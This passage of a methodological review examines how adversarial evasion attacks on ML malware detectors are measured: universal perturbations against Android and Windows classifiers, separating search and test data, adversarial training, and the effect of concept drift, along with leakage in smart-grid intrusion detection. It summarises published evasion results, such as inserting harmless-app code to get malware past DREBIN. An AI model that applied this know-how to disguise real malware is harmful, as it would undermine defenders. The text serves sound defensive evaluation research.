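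The adversarial test set has to stay out of the attack search even after the first result, because adjusting the attack and scoring it on the same files would be test snooping. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews theory on such reuse, which generally shows that bias in later stages is small if earlier stages revealed little information about the data. A researcher who sees only whether the attack passed a fixed threshold learns less than one who sees which files evaded detection.

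Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, show how to judge the damage when partitions do overlap. They assumed an attacker who knows 10% of the classifier's training data. They used that data to train a stand-in classifier and compute a universal perturbation against that classifier, then scored the perturbation on all the training malware, including what the attacker knew. With the smallest perturbation on BODMAS, 77.7% of the malware evaded the real classifier.

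Even if every known file had evaded, the rate on the other nine tenths would have been at least (0.777 − 0.1)/0.9, or 75%, so the overlap with the search adds at most 2.5 percentage points to the overall rate. It matters more that the classifier had trained on every file used to calculate that rate. Yang and colleagues say that malware from two months after the training period gave similar results, which is reassuring, but they do not give the figures.

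### Results on Android and Windows

For Android, each modification inserts a piece of code from a harmless app into a malicious one without removing anything. Labaca-Castro and colleagues tried all 1,395 modifications on the detected malware in the exploration set and kept the one with the highest UER. They then repeated this on the altered apps until they had applied ten modifications, every app evaded detection, or no modification helped further.

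The best single modification got 4,413 of the 4,503 test apps past DREBIN, a UER of 98%. Two modifications got all of them through.

Picking the best of 1,395 modifications could hardly have produced this result, even without separate partitions. On their own, 46% of the modifications had a UER below 10%, but 5%, or about 70, reached at least 90%. Labaca-Castro and colleagues also built 1,000 chains by choosing modifications at random, and the median chain had a UER above 90% after five modifications. The winner's curse does not affect that figure because nothing was selected for its performance. The result also means that an attacker does not need to know DREBIN's weights.

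The Windows attack has to alter real files, but the EMBER dataset contains only extracted features, so Labaca-Castro and colleagues collected 1,100 malicious programs from public repositories, all of which the classifier detected. They used 100 for exploration and 1,000 for the adversarial test. Some of these programs may also be among EMBER's training files, which would probably make the attack look slightly weaker.

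The attacker had ten general kinds of edit. One edit seldom changes the classifier's verdict, so at first the number of evasions does little to show which edit is best. The search therefore used the classifier's confidence that a file is malicious, and at each step kept the edit that lowered the average confidence most. This assumes the attacker can see confidence scores.

The pipeline could not process eight test files. Of the other 992, the best sequence of four edits got 298 past the classifier, or 30%. The best single edit got 27% past it, so the longer search added little. Labaca-Castro and colleagues also checked whether the altered programs still ran. One sequence, included as a control, broke 301 files, compared with an average of 33 for the others. Counting broken files as successes would have made the evasion rate misleading, because malware that does not run is no use to an attacker.

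They attribute the gap between 98% and 30% to the smaller range of edits available for Windows programs and the greater risk of breaking them. The 30% figure therefore depends on the tools available when they ran the experiment, and better tools might raise it without any change to the classifier.

### Gaps in the separation

The 30% is the best score among six sequences that Labaca-Castro and colleagues ran on the adversarial test set. One of the six was a deliberately poor control. They had used the exploration set to reduce the number of candidates, but they made the final choice using test results. With six candidates and 992 files, the bound on the bias from this choice is √(ln 6 / 1,984), or 0.03. The actual bias is almost certainly smaller, since most of the sequences share their first edits and four of the six scored between 29% and 30%.

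The decision threshold matters much more. A later experiment on the same kind of classifier used two score thresholds, above which a file counted as malware. For sequences of four edits, the UER was 34.1% with a threshold of 0.90 and 20.3% with a threshold of 0.87. An attack that leaves a file's score close to the threshold can look strong or weak depending on where the designer sets the threshold.

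*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* divides 7,000 malicious files into 4,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The final choice between attacks can therefore use the validation files, which avoids the best-of-six problem.

The overlap is more obvious in a preliminary experiment by Labaca-Castro and colleagues, which compares universal perturbations with changes tailored to each file. The experiment changes feature values directly, without producing working programs. For a neural network, they chose the features to change by averaging the network's sensitivity to each feature over the malware in the test set, then evaluated the attack on the same malware.

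The experiment also used a linear classifier, for which the problem does not arise. The attack adds the features with the most negative weights, which anyone can read from the trained classifier without looking at any test files. With 20 added features, all the attacks on both classifiers succeeded more than 95% of the time.

For the neural network, the bound puts the expected bias at no more than about 0.1, since choosing 20 of DREBIN's 5,000 features allows about *e*¹²⁸ combinations and the test set held about 7,000 malicious apps. A bias of that size is enough to obscure the difference between universal and tailored changes at low strengths, where the two were close. It does not undermine the general finding that universal perturbations work, which the later experiments confirmed with separate data.

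The Android sample counts are also inconsistent. Labaca-Castro and colleagues describe a corpus of 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps, 170,257 in total, but their training, exploration and test sets together contain only 151,637. They probably ran the experiment on a smaller version of the corpus. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) describes an AndroZoo corpus from the same two years, with the same labelling rule, that contains 135,859 benign and 15,778 malicious apps, which is also 151,637 in total.

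The detection figures fit this explanation. A third of the 15,778 malicious apps is about 5,200 test apps. DREBIN detected 4,503 of these, or 86%, which is close to its reported recall of 0.855. With the larger corpus, the share would be only 77%. The discrepancy makes the experiment harder to repeat but does not affect whether the partitions were separate.

### Perturbations that researchers call universal afterwards

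Some studies derive universal perturbations from attacks on individual samples instead of searching for them directly. In *StratDef*, Rashid and Such (2022) proposed a defence that switches between several classifiers so that an attacker cannot tell which one will judge a file. To test it, they used stand-in classifiers to attack malicious test samples one at a time and kept the altered samples that worked, which gave 4,608 samples for the original DREBIN data. They then counted a change as universal if exactly the same change had worked on several samples. This applied to 1,541 of the DREBIN samples and to 2,217 of 5,640 samples from SLEIPNIR, a Windows dataset.

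Most of the defences, including StratDef, stayed above 90% accuracy against these samples. In their 2023 study, Rashid and Such used the same method against a wider range of defences of this kind. The average evasion rate was 20% on DREBIN, 4.7% on SLEIPNIR and 3.3% on AndroZoo, and they concluded that universal perturbations were less successful than their other attacks.

That conclusion is too strong, because a change that recurs by chance is different from one designed to work on many files. Suppose an attack on 1,000 files produces one change that works on three of them. The method would classify this change as universal, although its universal evasion rate (UER) might be 0.3%. The actual UER is unknown because nobody tried the change on the other 997 files.

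The missing failures can bias the result in either direction. The method probably understates what a determined attacker could do, because it doesn't search for changes that work on many files. But it also keeps only samples that have already evaded a stand-in classifier, and those are more likely than most to evade the real one.

The 3.3% on AndroZoo and the 98% that Labaca-Castro and colleagues found, probably on the same apps, measure different things. The classifiers and the attacker's access to them also differed. A better test of recurring changes would find them on one half of the malware, apply each one to every detected file in the other half, and report the success rate there.

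### Testing a defence on attacks it has not seen

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the designer adds altered malware to the training data with its correct label. Attacks then need to be partitioned as well as files, because the classifier learns from both. A classifier trained on one perturbation may simply recognise it, so testing on that perturbation would show only that the training worked, even if the test files are new.

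StratDef's main evaluation has this weakness. Rashid and Such generated the altered samples from malware in the test set, used some of them for adversarial training and for choosing classifiers, and scored the defence on samples from the same pool. They describe the attacker and the defender as generating samples independently, but both run the same attacks on the same malware. In a further, more convincing experiment, the attacker knows nothing about the defence, queries it to train a new stand-in classifier, and attacks that. None of the classifiers had trained on the resulting samples. At worst, 19% of them evaded StratDef on DREBIN, a better result than Rashid and Such found for the other defences they compared.

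For a universal perturbation, a sound test of a hardened classifier needs a fresh search:

1. Find perturbations on training malware and train the classifier to resist them.
2. Search for a new perturbation against the hardened classifier, using exploration samples that played no part in its training.
3. Score the new perturbation on the adversarial test set.
4. Measure recall and false alarms on the clean test set.

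The exploration set has to remain unseen in the first step. If the defender has trained the classifier on altered copies of the exploration malware, the search in the second step may miss perturbations that work on other malware.

Labaca-Castro and colleagues follow this approach for Android. During the last rounds of training, they search for the strongest perturbation on each batch of training malware and add altered copies to the batch. Afterwards they attack the finished classifier afresh. The table shows results for chains of up to ten modifications. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%, and the last column combines it with the UER as above, so it is approximate:

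| Classifier | Recall on ordinary malware | UER after a fresh search | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no defence | 0.900 | 99.5% | Under 0.01 |
| Neural network, trained only on large artificial feature changes | 0.347 | 3.6% | 0.33 |
| Neural network, trained on universal perturbations | 0.871 | 19.7% | 0.70 |
| Linear DREBIN, trained on universal perturbations | 0.761 | 82.6% | 0.13 |

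The second classifier has the lowest evasion rate (UER), but it detects only about a third of unaltered malware, and the UER counts only files that a classifier detects before they are altered. The third classifier detects about twice as much altered malware and far more unaltered malware. The evaluation of a defence should therefore include the clean test set, and evasion rates of different classifiers are hard to compare without their recall.

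In the last row, the hardened linear classifier had a UER of only 17.4% with a single modification, so a test limited to shallow attacks would have made the defence look successful. With ten modifications, the UER was 82.6%. Labaca-Castro and colleagues had expected this, because a linear classifier has too little flexibility to learn new attacks without forgetting earlier ones.

A fresh search is useful only if the search method is effective. On Windows, the researchers also tried genetic programming as the search method against the undefended classifier. For sequences of up to ten edits, it found a UER of 3.5%, compared with 32.4% for the step-by-step search. Anyone who had used only genetic programming would have concluded that the undefended classifier was already safe. Running the same search against both the original and the hardened classifier guards against this mistake, because a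 search that fails on the original cannot be used to judge the defence.

The Windows defence looks very strong by that standard. The step-by-step search reached at most 2.6% against the hardened classifiers, though hardening lowered recall on ordinary malware by about eight percentage points. But the fresh search used the same ten edits as the attack that shaped the defence, and the Android search likewise drew on the same 1,395 modifications. These experiments test new combinations of known changes on new files, and Labaca-Castro and colleagues say they cannot promise protection against other kinds of change.

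A researcher could test this further by dividing the modifications as well as the files. For example, the defender could train against 1,000 of the Android modifications, and the attacker could search among the other 395. A low UER would then be evidence that the classifier had learned something more general than a list of known changes.

### How large the exploration set should be

If the researcher reports the score from the search itself, the bound gives the number of samples needed to keep the bias below a chosen limit *b*:

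*n* ≥ ln *k* / 2*b*²

| Possible results of the search | Bias under 0.10 | Bias under 0.05 | Bias under 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 single edits | 120 | 460 | 2,900 |
| 1,395 single modifications | 360 | 1,450 | 9,050 |
| 10,000 sequences of four edits | 460 | 1,840 | 11,500 |

The number of candidates has little influence because only its logarithm enters. Halving the permitted bias takes four times as many samples.

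If the adversarial test set is separate from the exploration set, the reported figure is unbiased whatever the size of the exploration set. With a small exploration set, however, the search may by chance settle on a mediocre perturbation. The figure then describes a weak attack, and a reader may conclude that the classifier is safer than it is.

In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri and Garg (2017) tested the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with search sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Success on unseen images rose with each increase in set size for all the networks they compared. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a replication on a small dataset, searched with 1,000 images and reached a success rate of 56% against a target of 80%.

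Other methods need much less data. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports fooling a classifier on more than half of 10,000 images with a perturbation computed from 32 others, although larger search sets did better. Mopuri and Garg computed perturbations without any images, by making the network's internal layers respond as strongly as possible. These perturbations changed the predicted labels of 44% to 82% of the test images, depending on the network. However, they used 1,000 held-out images to decide when to save the perturbation, so the attack still had a small exploration set even though it was described as needing no data.

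Malware researchers should count only the samples that the search uses. The Android exploration set has 10,160 apps, but the search for the best modification tests candidates only on malware that DREBIN detects. If the set has the same class ratio as the rest of the corpus, about 900 apps remain. For a single modification, the bound on the search score's bias is about 0.06, rather than the 0.02 that 10,160 samples would give.

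The Windows exploration set of 100 files is small, but each file gives more information than the bound assumes because the search used confidence scores and not just verdicts. The leading sequences were within about one percentage point of each other on the adversarial test set, so choosing the wrong one would have made little difference to the attacker. With a richer set of edits, 100 files would be harder to justify.

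Near copies further reduce the useful size of the exploration set. Nine hundred malicious apps from three families may be little more useful to a search than a few dozen varied ones. With a random split, the same families will also dominate the adversarial test set, so a high UER may mean only that the perturbation works on those families. Splitting the malware by family would show whether the perturbation works on other families.

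For an attack with about a thousand candidate modifications, 1,000 or more detected malicious files from many families seems a reasonable exploration set. The adversarial test set needs to be at least as large if small differences matter. With 992 files, an evasion rate of 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the Windows experiment could not reliably distinguish a sequence that evades 30% of the time from one that evades 29%.

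## Splitting by time when the attack is being measured

Labaca-Castro and colleagues tested universal perturbations on a random split, although three of them had co-written *TESSERACT*. Their reason fits in one sentence of the paper, but it has three steps:

- Malware changes over time, so a classifier misses some later malware even if nobody attacks it.
- A test on later malware would count those misses as successes of the attack.
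- A random split removes the time gap between training and test files, so the evasion it measures comes from the attack alone.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues made the same argument at more length in an earlier paper, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). They attacked DREBIN by inserting code from harmless apps into malicious ones, using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and a random split with 66% for training. They wrote that with a temporal split, nobody could tell whether the attack had exposed a weakness in the classifier or malware developers had found other ways to avoid detection. They also called the random split the hardest test for the attacker, because a classifier is probably more confident about files that resemble its training data. How drift and attacks interact was, in their words, "still unknown".

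The two papers share three authors, so their agreement is not independent support for the argument.

### Scoring only detected malware

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained seven Android malware detectors on apps from 2021. Before anyone had altered a file, the detectors missed an average of 35.6% of other malware from 2021 and 95.0% of malware from 2024.

A temporal test credits those misses to the attack only if the researcher scores files that the classifier already missed before they were altered. Pierazzi and colleagues altered only the 5,330 of their 5,952 malicious test apps that DREBIN detected, and Labaca-Castro and colleagues also altered only detected files. This selection excludes files the classifier already misses, whatever their date, so both groups had already removed most of the problem that their random split was meant to solve.

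In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) updated Windows malware detectors each month and tested attacks on malware from the following month. They attacked only files that the detector had correctly flagged, to separate the attack's effect from the detector's own failures.

The separation is incomplete, because later malware that a classifier still detects may be easier to disguise. Suppose DREBIN's decision threshold is 1.0 and an attack adds a string with a weight of −0.4. The attack lowers the score of a trojan from the training period from 1.6 to 1.2, and DREBIN still flags it. In a later version of the trojan, one string has been replaced with a new one that has no weight, so the score is 1.3. DREBIN flags this version too, but the same attack lowers its score to 0.9, and it escapes detection. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept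 Drift* suggests the same mechanism, in which drift moves samples closer to the decision boundary while the classifier still gets them right.

The results in *REPLICANT* fit this explanation. McFadden and colleagues scored attacks only on malware that all seven detectors caught, and left the detectors unchanged as the malware got newer. One attack had learned which pieces of harmless code to add, while a control chose them at random:

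| Age of the malware | Learned attack | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Same year as the training data | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| One year later | 78.7% | 58.9% |
| Two years later | 89.4% | 77.1% |
| Three years later | 95.4% | 87.6% |

The control involves no skill, so its rise of 41 percentage points must be due to the files. The later malware that these detectors still caught was easier to disguise. This supports Pierazzi and colleagues' claim that a test without drift is the hardest for the attacker.

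It also suggests a better argument for such a test than the one they gave. The learned attack leads the control by 24 points in the training year but by only 8 points three years later. Old detectors are poorly suited to showing which of two attacks is stronger, because almost any attack gets past them.

McFadden and colleagues, who include Pierazzi and Cavallaro, use malware from the year after training for their main results. They describe this as realistic and avoid a longer gap in those experiments because drift would inflate the attack's success rate. The concern was the same in 2019, but they now limit the gap rather than remove it.

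### Reusing an attack on future files

Labaca-Castro and colleagues say that a separate exploration set simulates someone who sells evasion as a service, because the seller will reuse the perturbation on future files. They then explain why they did not split by date.

These two choices conflict. The random split draws the exploration set and the test set from the same two years, so the search may use an app from December 2018 and the test an app from March 2017. The test apps are new to the attacker, but they don't come from a later period than the exploration apps. Someone selling evasion would have to deal with drift, since customers will bring new malware and the detector will be some months old.

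Drift could hardly have inflated the result for the Android attack, because it got nearly every detected file past DREBIN. The Windows attack had a 30% success rate, so it could have looked considerably stronger on later files.

A perturbation could also lose strength over time, depending on whether the defender retrains the detector. If the detector is linear and nobody updates it, an added string keeps its weight and lowers the score of next year's malware by as much as this year's, unless the file already contains the string. If the defender retrains, the weights change and the string may no longer lower the score.

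McFadden and colleagues tested this with attacks that they had trained once and then left unchanged for three years. The success rates below are averages over time, on the same scale as AUT:

| Detectors | F1 on ordinary apps | Attack with full access to the detector | Attack that sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Updated monthly with 400 labelled apps | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |

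Updating the detector nearly doubled its F1 but barely slowed the attacks, so drift and vulnerability to attack are at least partly separate problems. The experiment doesn't quite test universal perturbations, though, because the trained attack chooses different modifications for different files instead of applying one fixed perturbation.

### An example with 1,000 files

Suppose a company tests its detector on 1,000 unseen malicious files from the period of its training data and 1,000 from a later period. The attack is the same in both cases.

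| | Same period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Detected after the attack | 600 | 300 |
| Total evasion | 40% | 70% |
| Evasion among detected files | 33% | 50% |
| Evasion added by the attack | 30 points | 30 points |

The harm to the company depends on total evasion. A researcher who reported the 70% as the attack's success rate would be making the mistake that Labaca-Castro and colleagues describe, because 40 of those 70 points come from files that the detector misses even without the attack. Added evasion measures the attack's own contribution, which is 30 points in both periods.

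Evasion among detected files, the measure that most of these papers use, lies between the two. It rises from 33% to 50% although the attack gets 300 files through each time, because the detector caught fewer files to begin with. Let *m*₀ be the share of malware that the detector misses without the attack, and *m*₁ the share that it misses with it. Then

added evasion = *m*₁ − *m*₀

evasion among detected files = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (1 − *m*₀)

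The denominator is the detector's ordinary recall. If recall falls and the added evasion stays the same, the second figure goes up.

That rise is real, because a file that the later detector would have caught has a 50% chance of getting through with the attack, compared with 33% in the earlier period. For example, both periods could have 300 files scoring just above the threshold, close enough for the attack to push them below it, while the earlier period has another 600 files well above the threshold and the later period has only 300.

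Added evasion has its own weakness, because it cannot exceed recall. Pierazzi and colleagues also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly over the features. Sec-SVM detected 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps, compared with 5,330 for the ordinary version. Every app that their tools managed to alter evaded both classifiers. If the remaining apps had also evaded them, the added evasion would be 90 points for DREBIN and 69 for Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM would look more robust on this measure only because it misses more malware before the attack.

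The figures in *REPLICANT* allow a rough version of the same calculation on real detectors:

| Age of the malware | Missed without attack | Success among detected files | Added by the attack | Total evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 35.6% | 70.0% | 45 points | 81% |
| One year later | 63.8% | 78.7% | 28 points | 92% |
| Two years later | 86.6% | 89.4% | 12 points | 99% |
| Three years later | 95.0% | 95.4% | 5 points | Nearly 100% |

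The last two columns are estimates. The misses come from detectors trained on 2021 apps, while most of the success rates also cover detectors trained on 2022 apps and include only files that all seven detectors caught. Those files are probably harder to disguise than the rest, so the attack's true contribution may be somewhat larger.

In this table, whether drift makes the attack more effective depends on the measure. Over three years, the chance of disguising a detected file rises from 70% to 95%, but the share of all malware that gets through because of the attack falls from 45% to 5%. The second figure falls because the classifier comes to miss nearly all malware even without an attack.

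### Measuring old and later files, with and without the attack

A design that reports both quantities needs four measurements of one classifier. For the 1,000-file example, they are:

| | Unaltered | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malware from the training period | 10% missed | 40% missed |
| Later malware | 40% missed | 70% missed |

Comparing the cells in a row gives the effect of the attack, and comparing the cells in a column gives the effect of drift. A random split fills in only the top row. An ordinary temporal evaluation, without an attack, fills in only the lower left cell, and a careless one with an attack fills in only the lower right. The company cares most about the lower right cell but needs the other three to explain it.

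The experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off date. Divide the earlier files at random into training, exploration and held-out test files. Take later malware and goodware from the same months, as *TESSERACT* requires.
2. Train the classifier and set its decision threshold using earlier files only, then leave both unchanged.
3. Search for the attack on the exploration malware. Any harmless apps that supply code for it must also date from before the cut-off.
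4. Freeze the attack. Score the held-out earlier malware and the later malware once each, unaltered and altered, and record both verdicts for every file.
5. Measure the false positive rate on goodware from both periods, because a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on old files may not do so on new ones.

The attack should go into every malicious file in step 4, including those the classifier already misses. Code borrowed from a harmless app brings other features with it, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that some of these can point towards malware. An attacker who alters every file without checking may therefore cause the classifier to detect some files it would have missed. Suppose in the later period the attack gets 320 of the 600 detected files through but exposes 20 of the 400 the classifier was missing. Total evasion is still 70% and the net contribution is still 30 points, but evasion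 among the originally detected files is 53%.

*When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, 2024) provides some evidence of this. It compares altered malicious network traffic with the unaltered originals, over gaps of eight days and four years. The attacker does not know that drift has already weakened the detector. The alterations lowered detection overall, but some of them raised it.

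The four measurements also show whether drift and the attack reinforce each other. The interaction is the effect of the attack on later files minus its effect on earlier ones, which in the example is (70 − 40) − (40 − 10) = 0. In the estimates from *REPLICANT*, it is 28 − 45 = −17 points after one year. Researchers who report an interaction need to say which scale they used, since the attack's effect in points fell while its success rate among detected files rose.

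If the attack succeeds more often on detected files from the later period, the researcher can check whether this is because those files lie closer to the threshold. The check needs only the classifier's scores from before the attack. If closeness to the threshold explains the rise, the attack should succeed about equally often in both periods among files that started with the same score. If it still succeeds more often on later files, something else has changed, such as the mix of malware families. Adding a row for a retrained classifier would show how much of the loss an update repairs.

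Comparing several detectors complicates the choice of files, because each one detects different malware. Li and colleagues compared nine detectors, an undefended one and eight hardened versions, and attacked only files that all nine detected. McFadden and colleagues use a similar rule. This rule makes the comparison fair, but it can leave few files. For September 2024, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, only 54 malicious files qualified, though the corpus has 1,337 from that month. A success rate measured on 54 files can have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The remaining files are also the ones the detectors were most confident about, so the result probably understates what an attacker could do.

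Li and colleagues also report recall on unaltered malware. Training on altered copies of both older and newer malware cut the success rate of an attack that edits real Windows programs to about 3%, but lowered this recall by 32% to 44%. Training on altered copies of the newer malware alone cut the attack's success rate to about 5%, with almost no loss of recall.

### Android apps from 2008 to 2020

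*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* comes close to the four-measurement design. It uses KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020, and dates each app by its last update. One version of the data comes from about 64,000 apps run on an emulator, and the other from about 78,000 run on real phones. The static features are 166 permissions and system messages that an app declares. The dynamic features are counts of 288 kinds of system call.

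The study tests seven models: two built from decision trees, a nearest-neighbour method and four neural networks. It trains and tests them under three protocols:

- Same-year: train on some of a year's apps and test on the rest.
- Cross-year: train on one year and test on later years without updating the model.
- Expanding-window: train on every app up to a given year and test on later ones.

The attack makes small changes to the feature values. To find them, the study trains a simple linear classifier on the same period as the target and computes the changes that would mislead it, then applies these changes to the seven models. Four measures describe the results:

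- Adversarial accuracy is the share of altered samples that the model still classifies correctly.
- The attack success rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that the changes reverse.
- RobustDrop is the adversarial accuracy in the same-year test minus the adversarial accuracy in a later year.
- The amplification factor is the attack success rate in a later year divided by the same-year rate.

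In the 1,000-file example, adversarial accuracy is 60% in the same period and 30% later, so RobustDrop is 30 points. The attack adds the same amount of evasion in both periods, so ordinary drift accounts for all of RobustDrop. The amplification factor is 1.5.

The study's summary figures for the main attack are:

| Data and protocol | Accuracy, unaltered apps | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success | RobustDrop |
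|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, static, cross-year | 0.807 | 0.498 | 0.222 | 0.105 |
| Emulator, static, expanding | 0.827 | 0.563 | 0.256 | 0.036 |
| Phones, static, cross-year | 0.861 | 0.596 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
| Phones, static, expanding | 0.874 | 0.615 | 0.236 | 0.014 |
| Emulator, dynamic, cross-year | 0.743 | 0.728 | 0.003 | 0.180 |
| Emulator, dynamic, expanding | 0.605 | 0.572 | 0.031 | 0.227 |
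| Phones, dynamic, cross-year | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.002 | 0.169 |
| Phones, dynamic, expanding | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.026 | 0.187 |

RobustDrop grew with the number of years between training and testing, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.76 in the cross-year tests. The study interprets this as an association between the passage of time and reduced robustness. For dynamic features, however, nearly all of the loss must be ordinary decay, because the attack reversed only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct verdicts in those tests, while RobustDrop was 0.17 to 0.18. Measuring robustness with RobustDrop therefore confuses decay with the effect of the attack, which is the error that Labaca-Castro and colleagues wanted to avoid.

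With static features, adversarial accuracy fell faster than accuracy on unaltered apps in several cross-year tests, especially for models trained on the earliest years. Ordinary decay alone would not explain this. But the median amplification factor was 1.02 on the emulator data and 1.00 on the phone data, so in a typical later year the attack was about as successful against correct verdicts as in the training year.

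The results on retraining also conflict. RobustDrop is much smaller for static features with an expanding window, and the study concludes that this kind of retraining weakens the attack. But its table shows the attack success rate rising from 0.222 to 0.256 on the emulator data and from 0.182 to 0.236 on the phone data. Two other controls, one with smaller training sets and one using only the latest three years, do not resolve the conflict. Attack success on static features was highest with the three-year window, at 0.298 and 0.278.

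The columns of the table are not safe to combine. On any single test set, adversarial accuracy must be at least the accuracy on unaltered apps multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. For the first row that product is 0.63, but the table lists an adversarial accuracy of 0.498. The figures are probably medians, or averages over different sets of runs.

The study acknowledges most of its other limits. It changes numbers in a table and never builds a working app, so some of the altered samples may not correspond to any installable program. It generates the changes using a stand-in classifier, and an attack aimed directly at each model might do better. A second attack method failed every time, but only because rounding its changes to valid feature values removed most or all of them. The study treats this as a failure of the attack, not as evidence of robustness.

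Comparisons over time are also limited because the measures cover all samples, including goodware, whose developers have no reason to evade a detector, and because the ratio of goodware to malware varies from year to year. The experiments use a single random seed, so small differences between protocols are hard to tell from chance.

### Old malware in a test of drift detectors

Some defenders use a drift detector, which flags files unlike the training data for an analyst to inspect. An attacker then has to evade both the classifier and the drift detector. Yang and colleagues tested universal perturbations against this combination on a mix of test files from two periods.

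The altered malware was the classifier's training malware. For BODMAS, this was 4,741 files dated up to September 2019. The drift detector selected from the corpus's November 2019 files, of which 2,494 were malicious and 3,718 benign. In most experiments the analyst could inspect 500 files, so an altered file counted as a success if the classifier labeled it benign and the detector ranked it as less drifted than the 500th most drifted file from November.

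Altering training malware probably favours the attacker. These files start out familiar to the drift detector, while the files they compete with are two months newer and may have drifted without being altered. A real attacker in November 2019 would more likely be disguising new malware, which might look unfamiliar before any alteration. Yang and colleagues mention similar results for the later month, which suggests that this bias is small over two months. Training malware is also of little use for measuring total evasion, since the classifier should miss few of those files unaltered.

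Scoring the November malware with and without the perturbation would give the bottom row of the four-measurement table. It would also show how many unaltered files the drift detector catches after the classifier has missed them, which is needed to tell how much protection the attack takes away.

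## The same question in intrusion detection and prompt filtering

Intrusion detectors look for attacks on a running network or computer. A malware corpus is a collection of separate files, but these detectors read a continuous record, such as network traffic or sensor readings. One attack can fill hundreds of consecutive rows. Researchers usually cut the record into short windows and classify each one, so random splits can inflate scores in a second way, even without drift.

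### Neighbouring records

Two consecutive windows from one attack are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of test windows in the training data even if attacks and normal traffic never change. In shuffled five-fold cross-validation, each neighbour of a test window has about a one-in-five chance of being in the test fold too, and both are there only about 4% of the time. About 96% of test windows therefore have an immediate neighbour in the training data.

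Malware families cause a similar overlap between training and test data, but that overlap can be realistic because a deployed malware detector does encounter new samples of families it trained on. An intrusion detector, however, has no labelled records from a few seconds later in the attack it has to detect. A score on shuffled windows therefore overestimates performance even without drift.

Time-blocked cross-validation removes most of this leakage. The researcher cuts the recording into long blocks and assigns each whole block to one fold. If a recording of 250 windows becomes five blocks of 50, only the windows at the edges of a block have an immediate neighbour in training. The classifier still trains on later blocks and tests on earlier ones, so the score does not measure the effect of drift. A temporal split includes drift because it tests on a later hold-out period.

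### The smart-grid experiment

Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, ran one detector through all of these tests. Their data come from a digitally controlled power grid, recorded during normal operation and during five kinds of attack. They combined the network traffic and electrical measurements into 1,529 half-second windows with 34 features each, and trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to name the kind of activity. The macro-F1 scores were:

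| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled five-fold cross-validation | 0.96 |
| Time-blocked five-fold cross-validation | 0.93 |
| Eight rolling splits, average | 0.88 |
| Single later hold-out period | 0.80 |

The single split trains on the first 75% of each recording and tests on the rest. Each rolling split trains on everything before a cut-off and tests on the next 15%, with cut-offs from 50% to 85% of the way through.

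Hoque and colleagues attribute the first drop of 0.03 to leakage between neighbours and the larger drops to drift. The amount of training data explains little of the fall to 0.80, because the single split trains on 75% of the windows and five-fold cross-validation on 80%. The rolling scores also tended to fall as the cut-off moved later, even though later cut-offs left more data for training.

The exact split between leakage and drift is less certain. The time-blocked scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, twice the size of the supposed leakage effect. The tests also use different windows, and the last quarter of each recording may be harder for any model. A size-matched random control, like the one described for malware, would help settle this.

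The score of 0.80 is low partly because of where the cut fell. The rolling splits ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, so a single split could have given anything from a large drop to a score slightly above the shuffled one. The average of 0.88 is a better summary, though the eight scores are not independent. If the cut-offs are evenly spaced, they are five percentage points apart and consecutive test periods share two thirds of their windows.

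Hoque and colleagues then compared shuffled and rolling tests for four other kinds of model. All five models, including the random forest, scored between 0.05 and 0.12 lower on the rolling tests. The largest drop was for a neural network that reads each window together with the four before it. It had the best shuffled score, 0.99, but came third on the rolling tests with 0.87. Consecutive inputs to this network share four of their five windows, so shuffling puts much of the test data in its training set. The researchers ran the time-blocked test only on the random forest, so the comparison can't separate leakage from drift for the other models.

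The drift in this experiment is very different from the drift in Android malware because each recording lasts only minutes, too short for attackers to develop new techniques. More likely, the attack moved through its stages or the background traffic changed. Either would count as concept drift in the broad sense, but neither is much evidence of how a detector's performance would change over a year in a real grid.

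Each kind of activity also comes from its own recording, so the detector can learn to recognise the recording instead of the attack. The two most influential features, packet count and total packet length in each window, could reflect either. The same problem arises when a corpus takes goodware from one app market and malware from another. Splitting by time does not help, because both sides of the split come from the same recordings. Even the 0.80 may therefore be too high, and Hoque and colleagues treat their scores on this dataset as an upper limit.

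### Industrial control datasets

*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies, 16 of them surveys, which together cover 83 datasets for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and other infrastructure. Random splits of individual rows were a recurring weakness in evaluation.

They also warn that a split by date can still leak. If windows overlap, one that straddles the cut puts the same sensor readings in both the training and test data. Researchers may also compute normalisation statistics over the whole record or tune the threshold on the test period. Normalising this way is probably the least serious of these mistakes, since it made no measurable difference in Roth's experiments.

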